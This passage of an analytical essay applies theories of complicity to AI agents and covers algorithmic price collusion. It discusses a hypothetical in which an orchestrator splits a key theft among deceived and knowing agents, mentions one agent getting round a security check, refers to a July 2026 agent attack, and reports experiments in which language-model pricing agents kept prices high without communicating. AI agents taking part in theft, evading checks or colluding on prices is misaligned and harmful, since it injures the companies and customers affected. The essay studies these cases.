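Pauer-Studer's objection concerns people who deny sharing the group's aim. Kutz discusses Miriam, a pacifist who works in a university laboratory on technology that is likely to end up in weapons. The US Defense Department pays for the research. Miriam says she only works in the lab, but Kutz answers that her activities make no sense unless she has also accepted the larger project. Pauer-Studer replies that this relies too much on psychology, since some people are very good at deceiving themselves. She would look at the norms of Miriam's professional role and ask whether Miriam can coherently describe that role as harmless. Pauer-Studer's approach suits AI agents, because what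 an agent writes about its own aims may be a poor guide to what it does.

### Agents that know, agents that don't and agents that refuse

Suppose now that the orchestrator tells six agents about the theft and tells another three that it is testing a backup. All nine send their parts, and the tenth agent, which also knows about the theft, refuses.

The six agents that know what their parts are for are the clearest candidates for complicity, but an agent can know this without intending to contribute to the theft. If it would send its part to anyone who asked, for any purpose, the theft doesn't explain why it sends the part. Finding a way round a security check because the theft would otherwise fail would be better evidence of a participatory intention.

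The three agents that believe the backup test is real made the theft possible, since six parts are not enough. Yet they intended to help with a test, so on Kutz's account they are not complicit in the theft. Their excuse would be weaker if the orchestrator had told them to send their parts to an address outside the company. In a similar case from Kutz, an engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe that some go into land mines. Kutz regards him as complicit despite his doubts about the company's aims. However, people often avoid finding out what their work is for, while whoever wrote an agent's instructions may be entirely responsible for its ignorance. Dividing a crime into tasks that look harmless can therefore remove the agents' complicity while making the person who divided it more culpable.

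The tenth agent neither stopped the theft nor took part in it, but we might still criticise it for not warning the company. If it had persuaded two others to refuse, the theft would have failed. An agent that objects and then sends its part anyway is in a worse position, because it still participates intentionally. Its objection may count in its favour, but mostly if it gave the others a real chance to stop.

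### Participation, blame and who answers

Whether an agent participated is a separate question from whether anyone can blame it. If a four-year-old knowingly helps her older brother steal sweets, we would say that she took part, but we would not blame her as we blame him.

Kutz's account of participation could apply to machines. Pauer-Studer notes that Kutz defines intentions by their function, as states that connect what agents perceive and believe with what they do. If AI agents can have intentions in this sense, they can have participatory ones. A sceptic would answer that each agent intended only to complete its own task. This is Miriam's defence, and it is more convincing for an agent that would have done the same task whatever purpose it served.

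Blaming the agents is harder to justify. Löhr and Fleig-Goldstein would hold some AI systems responsible, but Butlin and Viebahn's doubt about promises applies to blame too. The responses that Kutz expects of the airmen also require lasting memory. An agent can write a confession, but after a context reset it may have no record of what it confessed to. A company can shut the agent down, but that protects customers rather than holding the agent to account.

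If nobody can blame the agents, it doesn't follow that a person must be to blame for everything they did. There are three main candidates:

- The user is the obvious one if the user ordered the theft. The agents are then the means, and it hardly matters how many of them there were.
- The deployer, the company that put the agents to work, may be at fault if it let them send parts of the key anywhere without a check.
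- The developer may be at fault if it knew that its model tended to go along with such requests and released it anyway.

Several parties can be at fault at once, and one party's fault needn't reduce another's. In the July 2026 attack, OpenAI had trained the agents, run them and set their tasks, so there was little doubt about which company should answer for it, even though nobody there had ordered it. Responsibility is much harder to assign when three companies fill these roles and each could reasonably expect another to prevent the harm. Some philosophers accept that nobody may then be fully responsible for the harm.

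### Agreement and parallel conduct

In criminal law, an accomplice helps or encourages someone else to commit a crime and needn't have agreed to anything beforehand, while a conspiracy requires an agreement. The difference matters most when several people do the same thing at the same time, because they may have planned it together or acted separately for the same reasons.

In the United States, this distinction decides many price-fixing cases. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the antitrust law of 1890, applies only if firms have agreed in some form. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, lists several phrases that courts use for such an agreement, including a "meeting of minds" and a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Parallel conduct isn't enough. If two petrol stations face each other and each raises its price after reading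 the other's sign, both may just be pursuing their own profit.

Firms rarely write down agreements to collude, so courts accept circumstantial evidence, which they call "plus factors". These include a motive to conspire, actions that would be irrational in a competitive market, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. As in Searle's park example, identical behavior isn't enough to show that the parties are acting together. But a court can find an agreement that nobody put into words, so it doesn't need the open expressions of readiness that Gilbert requires for joint commitment.

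### Pricing agents that never communicate

Language-model agents can produce some of the effects of a price-fixing agreement without making one. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calls this "autonomous algorithmic collusion", meaning that algorithms reach prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. In the simplest version, firm 1 sells

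q₁ = 100e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units, where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and each unit costs 1 to make. The formula means that a firm loses customers gradually as its price rises, some to its rival and some altogether. If each firm gives the best reply to the other's price, both charge about 1.47 and earn about 22 per period. If one owner controlled both firms, it would charge about 1.93 and earn about 34 from each. But a firm that cut its price to 1.65 while its rival stayed at 1.93 would earn about 41, and the rival would earn less than 20. Each therefore has a reason to break ranks, unless it expects the other to retaliate.

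Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. Each agent saw both firms' past prices but only its own sales and profits, and kept notes from one period to the next. It was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that it should collude, and could communicate only through its prices. The experiment used two prompts, with 21 pairs for each. One prompt repeated that profit was the goal, and the other added that lower prices usually bring more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the first prompt, the two firms' total profit came close to that of a monopolist. The effect persisted with GPT-5.2.

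The agents' notes suggest that they set high prices to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When Fish and colleagues went back to early periods of the experiment and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices than before. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods.

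None of this requires a shared intention. An agent that keeps its price high because it fears retaliation is more like the stranger in Bratman's walking example than a friend on a walk. Researchers could test this by letting one agent offer discounts that its rival could never discover. If the agent kept its price high only out of fear, it should offer them, whereas a party to an agreement would have some reason not to. Without a joint project, Kutz's principle doesn't apply either, even though customers pay more.

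Other experiments show that the result depends on the market and on how a firm uses its agent. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market between them. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Most older pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost there. Two language-model agents could keep prices well above cost if they saw the full price history and set a new price every period. Pairs of agents moved towards competitive prices when they instead saw summaries of their own results and only occasionally set the probability of charging each price.

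Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They also conclude that an auditor can't judge a pricing agent from its model and prompt alone. This increases the deploying firm's responsibility, since the firm chooses what its agent sees and how often the agent acts.

### How US courts and regulators respond

Most of the legal cases so far involve firms that use the same pricing software, not separate language-model agents. In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, hotel guests allege that casino-hotels in Atlantic City sent confidential data on prices and occupancy to one program and followed its recommendations 90% of the time. The hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. This is surprising because casino-hotels earn most of their money from gambling and would normally want their rooms full.

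A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal on July 29, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) notes that the Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing go forward. The court held only that the guests' allegations, if true, make a conspiracy plausible. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, and in April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision.

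According to Holland & Knight (2026), courts increasingly ask whether competitors gave the pricing software confidential information that it pooled to recommend prices. If they did, a claim that they had an agreement may survive. A similar claim about the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment would probably fail, because they pooled nothing and saw only each other's prices.

The Justice Department has also focused on shared data. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* reports that the department argued in March 2025 that joint use of a pricing algorithm can be automatically illegal even if competitors use it in different ways. In November 2025 the department settled with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage may now use only rental data at least a year old, and a court-appointed monitor oversees the company. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered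 pricing tools* notes that courts have not yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms, because a 2015 case ended in a plea deal.

In *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech of May 2026, the department's head of criminal antitrust enforcement, Daniel Glad, considered language models that set prices. He suggested that a model could connect competitors if it learned from their confidential data and they knew this. He also suggested that a conspirator might send an AI agent to coordinate with other conspirators' agents. In his view, intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system", so using an agent is no defence for someone who knows what the agent is doing.

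This covers a manager who knowingly uses an agent to fix prices. Its implications are less clear for two shopkeepers who each buy a pricing agent, tell it to maximise profit and never learn why their prices stay high. Glad warns that "the model did it" only leads to further questions. But if the answers show that neither shopkeeper shared data or relied on an understanding with the other, it is hard to see what agreement a court could find.
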